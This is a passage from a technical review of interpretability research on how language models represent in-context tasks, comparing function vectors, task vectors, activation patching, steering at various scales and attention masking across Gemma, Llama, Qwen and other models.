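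| Parallel circuit and a wider set of links, including separators | 89.9% |

A clear pair such as "make → made" evidently has to be processed alongside ambiguous pairs such as "put → put" before it can outweigh them. When the arrow read the clear pairs from a prompt without ambiguous ones, accuracy dropped drastically, even though those pairs showed the past tense plainly. Having it read the ambiguous pairs from a prompt without clear ones made little difference, so the clear pairs don't seem to help by making "put → put" represent the past tense.

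The circuits show that task information gathers at the last arrow, but they don't show that it forms a single vector there. Each link covers all layers, so the arrow could receive part of the rule in layer 10 and another part in layer 20. Most of these links have their effect in the middle and upper layers.

### One prompt, one vector

Wang and colleagues, who share two authors with the circuit study, look at the function vector of a single prompt and ask what each demonstration contributed to it. They block the last token's attention so that it can read only the query and one demonstration, record the resulting vector v_i, and repeat this for every demonstration. Finally they fit the vector from the full prompt as a weighted sum:

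v ≈ w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_n·v_n

The weights depend on a demonstration's place in the prompt and are the same for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, with three to ten demonstrations, the fitted vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). It accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vector (an R² of 0.875). When injected into zero-shot prompts, the fitted vectors also recovered most of the real ones' effect. In a preliminary check with 20 demonstrations, the fit was looser, with R² as low as 0.69 for capitals in Gemma 2 9B.

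Part of this result follows from how attention heads work, because a head's output is already a weighted sum over the positions it reads. But the weights come from a nonlinear computation that could change completely when a demonstration is removed. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt each vector from the contributions of other prompts, and the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. This is lower than the fit from the prompt's own contributions, which shows that particular demonstrations affect the vector, but it is high enough to suggest that most of the vector's direction is common to prompts for the task. The average over a hundred prompts is therefore less likely to be a blend of unrelated states.

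The weights change when demonstrations can read one another. Here are those for past-tense prompts with five pairs, of which the second and fourth are clear and the others ambiguous:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 (clear) | Pair 3 | Pair 4 (clear) | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs isolated from one another | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary run | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

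When the pairs are isolated, the last one has the most influence, simply because it is recent. In the ordinary run it has almost none, and the two clear pairs dominate. Attention also shifts toward the clear pairs. In prompts with ten pairs, three of them clear, the clear pairs' share of the function-vector heads' attention to the demonstrations rose from 32% in isolation, barely above the 30% an equal split would give, to 61% in the ordinary run.

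Two different changes could make the ordinary run's vector better. The last token might attend more to the informative pairs (routing), or the pairs might hold better information for it to copy (content). Bakalova and colleagues had replaced both together, so their experiment could not separate them. Wang and colleagues do so with a two-by-two test. They take the routing from either an isolated run or an ordinary one, take the content from either, and score the resulting vector. Let F(1,0) be the score with ordinary routing and isolated content, and so on. The credit for routing is its average benefit under both kinds of content:

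φ_routing = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Suppose the isolated vector scores 0.40, ordinary routing alone raises the score to 0.60, ordinary content alone raises it to 0.45, and both together raise it to 0.70. Routing adds 0.20 if it is introduced first and 0.25 if it is introduced second. Averaging the two avoids having to choose an order, and attributes ½(0.20 + 0.25) = 0.225 of the total gain of 0.30 to routing and the other 0.075 to content.

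Wang and colleagues ran the test on six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with five ordinary and five ambiguous tasks and three prompt lengths. They tried two arrangements of each ambiguous prompt. The table counts the settings in which each factor earned at least 0.05:

| Prompts | Routing only | Content only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 | 180 |
| Ordinary | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 | 90 |

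Routing helped in 81% of the ambiguous settings, and content helped in 31%. In more than half of the ordinary settings, neither reached the threshold, so the model gained little from letting demonstrations attend to one another. Only improvements count toward the threshold, so these figures don't show that changes in content sometimes made the vector worse.

Unlike the circuit experiments, these scores don't measure how much a vector affects the run it came from. F is the model's accuracy on zero-shot prompts when Wang and colleagues inject the vector at the best-performing layer and scaling factor. For the larger Gemma models, they tried factors of up to 30. If better routing doubled a vector's length without changing its direction, the search could select half the scaling factor and F would not rise, even though the longer vector might matter a great deal in the original run. A vector may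 also become more effective in zero-shot prompts without changing the model's answer to the original prompt, because another route already supplied that answer. One could measure the effect on the original run by swapping the routing in a run with demonstrations and scoring that run's own answer.

The vector may also depend on the query, although the rule A(S) in Hendel and colleagues' equation takes only the demonstrations as input. Wang and colleagues found that in most ambiguous tasks the demonstrations determine which pairs get attention, while the query mainly affects how much attention the pairs get in total. But in the ambiguous capitalisation task the query had the larger influence on which pairs the heads attended to, and in the ordinary capitals task replacing the query more reliably weakened the vector. Bakalova and colleagues did not find any effect of similarity, but this need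 not conflict with these results, because they replaced queries with others that were valid for the task. The heads may respond to the query being a country, regardless of which country it is.

### Where the demonstrations stop mattering

If the last arrow has gathered the task by some layer, later layers should not need the demonstrations. Sia, Mueller and Duh tested this in 2024 in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* They used the mask from their earlier work on translation, which blocks attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. They gave each model five translated sentences between neutral "Q:" and "A:" markers and scored how closely its output matched reference translations.

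When masking began in the first layers, the models could barely translate. As the starting layer moved later, performance rose steeply over a few middle layers and then levelled off. For translation from English to French, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B levelled off around layer 16 of 32. Translation into English needed about three layers fewer. BLOOM 3B levelled off between layers 15 and 20 of 30, and GPT-Neo 2.7B around layer 25 of 32. Beyond these layers, access to the demonstrations brought little or no benefit.

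Sia and colleagues masked the query along with the examples to check whether later layers stop reading the prompt altogether. In the Llama models, performance then did not begin to rise until the mask started at a much later layer, and it often levelled off only a few layers before the end. In the earlier study, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, GPT-Neo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama models never matched their normal performance when the mask covered the entire input. So for a stretch of layers the models still need the sentence they are translating but no longer need the examples, which would not be the case if they consulted the examples afresh in every layer.

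The result may also help explain why Yang and colleagues' copied state did 18 points better when the receiving prompt contained demonstrations. In Sia and colleagues' experiment, the model can still translate when a mask stops later heads from reading the demonstrations directly. Those heads can read the query, whose states the demonstrations have already shaped. If Yang and colleagues' classification-style tasks work similarly, most of the 18 points would come from the query's states.

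Results on code generation differed between models. Llama 2, which does poorly at the task, improved only gradually as the mask moved up the layers, with no sharp transition. StarCoder2 7B, a model specialised in code, showed the usual rise and levelled off between layers 20 and 23.

The mask also leaves the layers below it unchanged. Each new token of a translation can attend to the demonstrations again in those layers, so the model may rebuild its representation of the task at every step. The mask doesn't show where that representation is, either. By layer 16, the query tokens have had as much opportunity as the last token to take in information about the task, and later heads can attend to all of them. The model could therefore stop attending to the demonstrations without having compressed them into a single vector.

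## Whether injected vectors match states the model reaches by itself

If the last position encodes the task by some layer, copying its state at that layer from a run with good demonstrations into a run with bad ones should repair the bad run. A function vector should also work when it is about as large as the change that demonstrations make at that position. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on two models, in one setting per model, and both predictions failed. However, they began with a case where an edit does change what a model computes from.

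### An edited state that the model computes from

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after each move in a sequence. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits depend only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model can't work it out by counting moves. The update rules come from Q8 and D8, the two eight-element groups in which the order of multiplication matters.

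The edit takes place in layer 12, at the token where the model has just written the hidden bit. The printed token stays the same, but the residual stream z changes:

z := z + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average stream in state s, and s̃ is the same state with its hidden bit flipped. P projects onto 16 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions, chosen to capture the difference between the bit's two values. Shih and colleagues call this subspace a register.

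Under both rules, flipping the current hidden bit also flips the next one, whatever the move. A model that computes from the edited value should therefore write the opposite of the bit it would have written without the edit. The model did this in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8. Edits in random subspaces of the same size had this effect in only about 2% of cases, because the model kept using the original state. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, the figures were 93% and 94%.

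A changed bit could still come from a vector that just makes "1" more likely. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The model's answer changed with the move, and the bit that fitted the actual move beat the bit that fitted the alternative by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. A vector that always favoured "1" would not give the fitting bit an advantage on balanced examples. They also copied in a state from a real run that had continued with a different bit. The model's answer fitted the current move in 80% of Q8 cases and 90% of D8 cases, and matched the copied run's continuation in the rest.

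This is stronger evidence than a changed answer because the edit supplies only one of two inputs. The model must combine that input with a move the experimenter can vary, and the rule determines the correct result in advance. Being able to read the bit from the stream doesn't guarantee that the model can use it this way. The bit was perfectly readable in the original model and in a version fine-tuned only on final answers, but both models stayed at chance after the same edit.

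Shih and colleagues then steered the Q8 model with a function vector built from five attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64.3% of held-out examples, so its effect on the model's output was similar to the register edit's. But the edits themselves differed. The function vector's edit was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.254. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function vector edit's squared length lay in the register's 16 dimensions.

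The percentages understate the overlap. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in those dimensions (16/3,584). The function vector may also contain about half of the register edit, along with much else, since its component along that edit is about 0.56 times as long as the edit itself (2.19 × 0.254). Shih and colleagues conclude only that the vector isn't a direct write to the register they found, and allow that later layers may turn it into one.

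### Natural states and natural sizes

The main test uses ordinary in-context learning: present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 64 test prompts per model has ten demonstrations and comes in a correct and a shuffled-label version. Every intervention starts from the shuffled version and acts on the last position, beginning about a quarter of the way through the model, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. The five interventions are:

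- replace the state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one;
- make that replacement at the chosen layer only;
- add the function vector at the chosen layer;
- add the function vector after shortening it to the distance between the shuffled and correct states, a natural-scale edit;
- add some other vector, stretched to the function vector's length.

Shih and colleagues score an intervention by the margin, the log probability of the right answer minus that of another answer from the same task. Its normalised effect is

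E = average gain in margin from the intervention / average gain from replacing the state at every layer

The denominator is 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. A gain of one nat multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by about 2.7. Replacement at every layer includes the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token, so for the first token of the answer it reproduces the correct prompt's prediction. An effect of 1 therefore means roughly the full benefit of having correct demonstrations.

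| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state, chosen layer and all later ones | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct state, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| *Other vectors at the function vector's length:* | | |
| Natural change on the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
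| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Qwen, copying the correct state at one layer gains about 0.06 nats, which improves the odds by 6%. The function vector gains about 2.4 nats, which improves them elevenfold. But the function vector is far longer than the median distance between the shuffled and correct states:

Qwen: 210.80 / 2.74 ≈ 77

Llama: 20.22 / 0.78 ≈ 26

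When the vector is scaled down to natural size, its effect is below 2% of the reference in both models. The correspondence condition therefore fails in these settings, because neither the model's own state nor the natural-sized vector has the same effect as the long vector.

The shortened vector's failure isn't evidence of a dormant pathway that switches on only for large vectors. In the toy network, the large vector's effect was out of proportion to its length. If the effect were proportional to length in Qwen, the shortened vector should score 0.544/77 ≈ 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. In Llama it should score 0.824/26 ≈ 0.032, which is within the 95% interval of the measured 0.017 (−0.002 to 0.035). However, testing two lengths can't show everything that happens between them, and layer normalisation could hide a threshold by dampening very long additions.

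The ratios of 77 and 26 are based on the lengths of the vectors as added, after multiplication by a coefficient of 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Without the coefficients, the lengths would be about 14.1 and 2.0, or 5.1 and 2.6 times the natural change, so most of the excess is deliberate amplification. Some of the remainder may arise because a function vector includes whatever its heads write for any task in this format. That common part largely cancels out of the difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt, because both have the same format.

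### What the long vector does

The comparison vectors show that length alone isn't enough, but the results differ between the two models. In Llama, only the function vector for Spanish has a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, the vector for another task works at least as well as the one for the past tense, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector works by supplying the past-tense rule. Perhaps the misleading pairs have less influence after a large push along any direction that demonstrations normally affect, and the model relies instead on what the words themselves suggest. These results don't test that explanation, nor do they show a general difference between Qwen and Llama, since the task, layer and coefficient also differ.

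Scaling up the natural change to the function vector's length helps in Qwen, so the correct demonstrations do move the state in a useful direction at layer 7, though not far enough to matter. It doesn't help in Llama, which suggests that the state at layer 8 contains little of the rule, or at least nothing that amplification makes usable.

Shih and colleagues next asked whether the model quickly turns the added vector into a lasting task state of its own. They added v at its usual layer ℓ and subtracted it again at a later layer m:

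h_ℓ := h_ℓ + v, then h_m := h_m − v

If the layers in between had already converted v into something else, its effect should remain after the subtraction. Shih and colleagues tested this with seven effective vectors in each model, drawn from four word tasks. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, from layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. By those depths, comparison vectors treated the same way had also begun to affect the answer. They therefore found no evidence of an early, self-sustaining task state.

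However, a state that the model uses could also fail this test. In the Q8 experiment, the edit was at layer 12, but cutting one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of its effect. If the model mostly reads the edit at layer 22, subtracting it at layer 15 would presumably cancel its effect. The test is evidence against quick conversion, but it doesn't distinguish a vector that the model ordinarily reads late from one that it never ordinarily computes.

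The last test asks whether the vector acts as a general signal for "the correct answer". Shih and colleagues gave the correct answer one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and swapped the labels between paired prompts. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when 0 is correct, and g₁ its effect on the same margin when 1 is correct. They split these into two parts:

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

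S is positive if the vector shifts the model towards the correct label, while T measures any shift towards a particular label, regardless of its meaning. In Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094. In Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225. Solving for the original quantities gives g₀ ≈ −1.41 and g₁ ≈ −0.78 in Qwen, so the vector pushed towards label 1 under both assignments. In Llama, it had almost no effect when 0 was correct (−0.03) and pushed towards 0 when 1 was correct (0.48).

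Without the vector, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%, so the models could mostly follow the prompts. The result rules out a general correctness signal. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the vector carries a task, because a vector that makes a model produce a Spanish word may well interfere when the prompt requires an arbitrary label.

### Why one-layer patching works in one experiment and fails in another

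Hendel and colleagues also replaced the last-position state at a single layer with a natural one, and their patched models kept most of their accuracy. The two experiments differ in their models, layer, receiving prompts and measure of success. Neither paper varies these one at a time, so any explanation of the conflict is an interpretation.

Layer depth seems the most likely cause. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where replacement works best. Shih and colleagues chose the layer where adding an amplified function vector works best, then tested replacement there. Adding a vector at an early layer may help because more layers can respond to it, but a copied state contains only the information accumulated by that layer.

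At layer 7 or 8, where the vector is inserted, the model's natural state may still lack much of the information about the task. Shih and colleagues built their function vectors from three heads in Qwen and one in Llama. If the paper lists each head's layer before its index, the Qwen heads are in layers 16 to 18 and the Llama head is in layer 13. If it lists the index first, the heads are still well after the insertion point. Either way, they haven't run yet when the vector is inserted, so the natural state at that layer can't contain their outputs.

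Other experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggest the same thing. Han and colleagues found that tasks were easiest to identify from the model's states at layers 13 and 15. When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the demonstrations, English-to-French translation performance levelled off only when the block began around layer 16. If English-to-Spanish translation is similar, heads in layers 9 to 16 still use the demonstrations after a patch at layer 8, and in a shuffled prompt those demonstrations contain the wrong pairs.

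The right layer to patch may also depend on the task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small transformers from scratch and found that task vectors form in middle or later layers depending on the task, and that task information is sometimes spread over several layers. A failed patch at one early layer, for one task in each model, is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network.

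The prompt that receives the patch could also matter. Hendel and colleagues' main experiment patches a prompt that contains only the query, so nothing contradicts the inserted state. In a shuffled prompt, later heads can still attend to ten mismatched pairs. But contradictory demonstrations alone don't make a patch fail. In Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task test, the model usually followed the inserted state over demonstrations of another task. Tang and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy in Llama 3 8B by copying part of a natural state into runs with corrupted demonstrations. An early patch and misleading demonstrations may do more damage together than either does alone.

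What counts as a natural change also depends on the prompt that receives the vector. Shuffled and correct prompts share their format and vocabulary, so their states are close together. A zero-shot prompt lacks both, so its state could be much farther from that of a run with demonstrations, and the same function vector would then look less extreme.

Nadaf's vectors are averages of that other difference, multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 5. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for capitals worked best at layer 6.5 on average across templates. Early layers can therefore respond to vectors that are at most a few times the average natural change, which complicates an explanation based on depth alone. However, Nadaf's prompts named the task, which made it easier for the vector to work.

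Finally, the task may be stored partly at positions that Shih and colleagues didn't patch. They note that the earlier tokens in their runs kept their states from the shuffled prompt, and that the task could be represented there, spread over several states, or built later. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some support for this. When the receiving prompt contained demonstrations, replacing the state at every arrow gave better accuracy than replacing only the last one in both Llama 13B and Pythia 12B, so the earlier arrows can evidently contribute something that one patched state doesn't.

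Repeating the one-layer replacement at every layer, in both shuffled and zero-shot prompts for the same model and task, would help show whether depth or the competing demonstrations explain the conflicting results. If the replacement started to work in shuffled prompts around layers 13 to 16 of Llama, depth would explain most of the conflict. If it worked in zero-shot prompts but never in shuffled ones, the competing demonstrations would be the better explanation.

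### Function vectors at their original length

Todd and colleagues add function vectors without a coefficient, so the largest part of the norm objection doesn't apply to them. There is also a limit on how long their vectors can be. Averaging can't make a head's output longer than it typically is, and a sum can't be longer than its parts laid end to end:

‖v_t‖ ≤ Σ ‖ā_ℓj‖ ≤ the sum of the heads' average output lengths

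Even so, the vector could be larger than the natural change at its insertion layer, because it adds the outputs of heads from several layers there at once. Without amplification, the vectors in Qwen and Llama would still have been 5.1 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change at their insertion layers. Finding out how GPT-J compares would require measuring the lengths, since they can't be inferred from accuracy.

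Better evidence comes from the variant that adds each head's average output at its own layer, which worked about as well. Each addition then has a natural size. The head's existing output remains, but doubling it distorts the model's state much less than adding a vector 26 or 77 times too long.

The procedure for selecting heads is even closer to a natural-scale edit, because it replaces one head's output instead of adding to it. The strongest head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average, and the strongest in the largest Llama 2 model raised it by about 0.037. Edits of ordinary size therefore have a modest effect, but no single head comes close to restoring the task.

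Todd and colleagues also raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 79.5% by adding the averaged full state at one layer. A one-layer edit made from natural states can thus have a strong effect on shuffled prompts. But this edit is about as long as an entire state, while replacing a shuffled state with a correct one changes only the difference between them. The result therefore provides little evidence about natural-scale changes, such as the failed patch in Qwen and Llama.

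The norm objection applies more strongly to later studies that search for the most effective coefficient, such as those by Da Silva and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, because their best scores don't show how well the vectors work at their natural size.

### How close a match has to be

It is too strict to require that an injected state exactly equal a state some prompt produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost never achieves this. There are only countably many prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and an added vector would have to move one of them exactly onto another.

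The proof covers vectors made from the difference between two averages, each over at least two prompts. For a steered state h̃ and some other prompt's natural state h′, consider

g(Θ) = ‖h′(Θ) − h̃(Θ)‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights. For the usual smooth activation functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g isn't zero, so a model that starts from random weights has probability zero of producing a match. They argue that ordinary training preserves this property. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces the states to coincide at one token, they will almost surely differ at the next.

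Vectors fail this standard whether or not they work like the model's own states. Even an added vector a millionth as long as the state would fail, although it would change nothing of interest. Correspondence depends on whether the injected state is close to natural ones in the respects that later layers respond to. Mishra and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that successfully steering a model doesn't show that a prompt could make it behave the same way.

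A shorter edit can leave a model's state further from the states it reaches by itself. Suppose that a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Moving the state from Monday to Thursday takes an edit of length 1.95 and ends at a state the model reaches by itself. Moving it only halfway takes an edit of length 0.97 but ends 0.22 from the centre, where the model represents no day.

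*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this idea with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering in a straight line made the model's outputs very different from their usual pattern. Steering along a curved surface fitted to natural states produced smooth transitions between neighbouring concepts, and outputs more like those of unsteered runs. A ratio of 77 is therefore suspicious, but the direction of the edit and the states around its endpoint also matter.

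### Vectors that no run has produced

The learned task vectors of Yang and colleagues work without being vectors the model computes, and their training objective helps explain why. For each vector θ, gradient descent reduces

−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is the query and y the right answer. Nothing in this objective rewards similarity to a state from a run with demonstrations, yet the resulting vectors work much better than extracted ones.

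Many different vectors can produce the same high accuracy. Suppose that later layers produce antonyms whenever w·h, a weighted sum of the entries of the state h, exceeds 1, and that demonstrations bring it to 1.2. Training could reach 1.2 with infinitely many vectors, because fixing w·h in a 4,096-dimensional stream leaves 4,095 directions free, and the trained vector could use directions that demonstrations never affect. Real tasks impose more conditions, but far too few to determine the model's own state.

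Yang and colleagues trained a vector for layer 0, the very start of the network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 92.9% accuracy. The model could hardly have formed a task state there by itself, because the last position has had little or no chance to gather information from the demonstrations. The vector also outperformed both lightweight fine-tuning methods they compared it with. The comparison is apt because a learned vector stores the results of training on many labelled examples, whereas a natural task vector has to come from the few in the prompt.

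Learned vectors also help when the prompt contains demonstrations. Adding one to prompts with eight demonstrations raised accuracy from just under 80% to 84.6%, while adding a function vector lowered it to 74.8%. The improvement would be surprising if the learned vector only duplicated a state the model had already formed. The vector may contain information that the demonstrations lack, or a stronger version of what they provide.

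A task vector partly encodes which answers are allowed. Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, to other datasets. Accuracy was 46.2% on RTE, a similar task with the same labels, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the rest. They attribute the exception to the shared labels. Since random guessing between two labels would score around 50%, the vector seems to have transferred the set of labels but not the ability to pick the right one.

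Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each task and found that those for the same task pointed in similar directions, which suggests that learned vectors aren't arbitrary. By contrast, the earlier *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) found that steering vectors fitted five times to a single prompt had similar lengths but different directions. A whole dataset probably constrains the solution more than one prompt does. But even if training produces the same solution every time, the model may not reach that solution by itself.

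Yang and colleagues also found that learned vectors make zero-shot runs on film reviews more like runs with demonstrations, and they conclude that the vectors capture the essence of in-context learning. They tracked three quantities across layers: how often the logit lens finds the right label, how far the right label's score exceeds the wrong one's, and how closely the hidden state aligns with the output directions for the labels. All three measure progress towards the answer, so almost any vector that makes the model answer correctly should improve them by the last layer. A more direct test would compare the learned vector with the change that demonstrations produce at the same layer, and check whether the part they share can induce the task without being rescaled.

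## Tasks and models without a single task vector

Most of the tasks in these experiments are easy to guess from one example. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, found that a single demonstration raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on country to capital from 0 to 70%, and that further demonstrations added little. They then asked whether task vectors also appear when no single demonstration gives the rule away. (A later version of the paper has the title *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*.)

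### A rule that needs several demonstrations

Their main categorisation task uses strings of one to ten random characters. The right answer is 0 for strings shorter than six characters and 1 for the rest:

> wkc → 0, fezgghijk → 1, niaps →

The first pair shows only that the boundary is above three characters, and the second only that it is at most nine. Of the six possible boundaries, two would make "niaps" a 1 and four would make it a 0. Determining the boundary takes several pairs together, and LLaMA 7B needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy.

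Zheng and colleagues copied the last-position state from a run with good demonstrations into one without informative demonstrations. On the capitals task, the patched model matched an ordinary one when the copied state came from a run with three or more demonstrations. On the string-length task, accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing between two labels.

They looked for the missing information with a saliency score, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. In both tasks, the connections that mattered most ran from the demonstrations' answers to the final arrow. This suggested that each answer position might hold part of the rule. To test this, they gave the model the same number of demonstrations with different strings and random labels, so that the prompt contained no rule. At one layer at a time, they replaced the states at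 all the answer positions with those from a run with correct labels. In the middle layers this largely restored performance, and patching more positions worked better. Resetting the answer positions in an otherwise normal run gradually lowered accuracy.

They repeated the comparison on other two-label rules. In the 2-D task, the label depends on whether the second of two numbers is at least as large as the first.

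| Rule | Ordinary demonstrations | One last-position state | Average last-position state | States at all answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length, letters a and b only | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| String length, all letters | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2-D, 8 demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2-D, 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

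In such tasks, the last position seems to hold some of the rule, though usually less than the answer positions do. Zheng and colleagues conclude that task vectors "do not exist" in these tasks, but in their own figures for the simplest strings, the average last-position state recovers 39% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 57% for the answer positions. On digits, the average state does slightly better than the answer positions, although the paper reports that the answer positions did better on every task.

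Unsurprisingly, patching every answer position works. By the middle layers, those states contain much of the information that the arrow ordinarily gets from the demonstrations, so copying them all comes close to restoring the demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues found the same path from answers to arrow in word tasks. The two tasks differ more tellingly in how patching works across layers. For capitals, patching the answers works best in earlier layers and patching the arrow works best in later ones, as if the information had moved from the answers to the arrow. Zheng and colleagues saw no such shift for string length.

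The answer positions might just store examples, such as "nine characters, label 1", for the model to compare with the query. A model that copied the label of the strings closest in length to "niaps" would do well without representing a boundary. To check, Zheng and colleagues found a subspace that encodes string length and projected it out of the states at the answer positions. Doing this in early layers hurt accuracy, but doing it around layer 13, where patching works, had little effect. They infer that the states there encode something more abstract than the original pairs. However, length could survive the projection in directions the method did not find, so the model could still be comparing the query with stored examples.

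A single vector could encode this rule, since the boundary is just one number. The failed patch is therefore evidence only about what LLaMA 7B does with such prompts.

### A vector that acts like one demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes a limit on what one vector can express. Its linear combination conjecture is that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. Wang and colleagues' fits in Gemma and Llama support the weighted sum. The limit, however, follows from the claim that the vector acts as one demonstration.

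The argument starts with a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Let x be the query and let each demonstration map x_i to y_i. Leaving out constants, one layer of such a model predicts

ŷ = Σ y_i (x_i · x) = W x, where W = Σ y_i x_iᵀ

Each demonstration contributes its output in proportion to how much its input resembles the query. The paper then adds an empty token to each pair to play the part of the arrow. It proves that training has critical points, where the gradient vanishes, at which the arrows hold weighted sums of the demonstrations:

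x_v = Σ β_i x_i and y_v = Σ β_i y_i

Trained weights closely resembled this solution. When the inserted vector is the prompt's only demonstration, W reduces to y_v x_vᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of y_v, whatever the query.

A rank-one matrix can't perform most tasks that run in both directions. Consider switching the case of a letter, with "a" as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). The demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" together give

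W = (0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, 0)ᵀ(0, 1)

which turns each letter into the other. A vector that weights the demonstrations equally has x_v = (1, 1) and y_v = (1, 1). For the query "a" it produces (1, 1), so both cases get the same score. If the first demonstration counts double, x_v = (2, 1) and y_v = (1, 2). The output is then (2, 4) for "a" and (1, 2) for "A". Both favour the capital, which is right for only one of them.

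No other rank-one matrix does better. Suppose W = u vᵀ swaps x and y. Both must be multiples of u, and W multiplies any multiple of u by the same number, c = v · u. Swapping twice restores x, so c² = 1 and y is either x (copying) or −x (negation).

The paper tested the prediction on LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. For the mixed tasks, each prompt combined a mapping with its inverse.

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Mixed, demonstrations | Mixed, vector |
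|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present tense to gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Letter case is the clearest failure. The model switches case perfectly when given demonstrations, but with the vector it tends to produce the right letter in the wrong case, much as in the small example. The past-tense row is weaker evidence, because the model is right only about half the time even with demonstrations. The vector works for antonyms, even though they also run in both directions. The paper explains this by treating antonymy as negation. That explanation requires the model to represent "cold" as something like the negative of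 "hot", which the accuracies alone don't establish.

Taken literally, the rank-one argument would also rule out turning "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because those outputs would have to be multiples of one vector. Yet the task vector scores 0.91 on capitalisation. LLaMA evidently gets the letter from the query and its own weights, and the vector only specifies what to do with it. A vector that amounts to "make it upper case" would then succeed on half of the mixed queries. On this reading, one vector still carries roughly one demonstration's worth of instruction, but the algebra does not describe how a language model follows it.

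Another possible explanation is that the copied state comes from a run with a different query. In a mixed prompt, the state at the arrow after "c" might encode "make it upper case", and the state at the arrow after "C" might encode "make it lower case". Copying the first state into a run on "D" would produce the wrong answer, even though the model has the right state without the intervention. The vector would then depend on the query, so Hendel and colleagues' equation would fail, but the model could still be using a vector at the last arrow. If this explanation is right, the patch should work when the two queries have the same case and fail when they don't.

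Accuracy also shows that a task vector is often worth more than one demonstration. These are the paper's results for LLaMA 13B, in per cent:

| Group of tasks | Vector, no demonstrations | One demonstration | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 |
| Algorithmic | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 |
| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 |
| Linguistic | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 |
| Mixed directions | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 |

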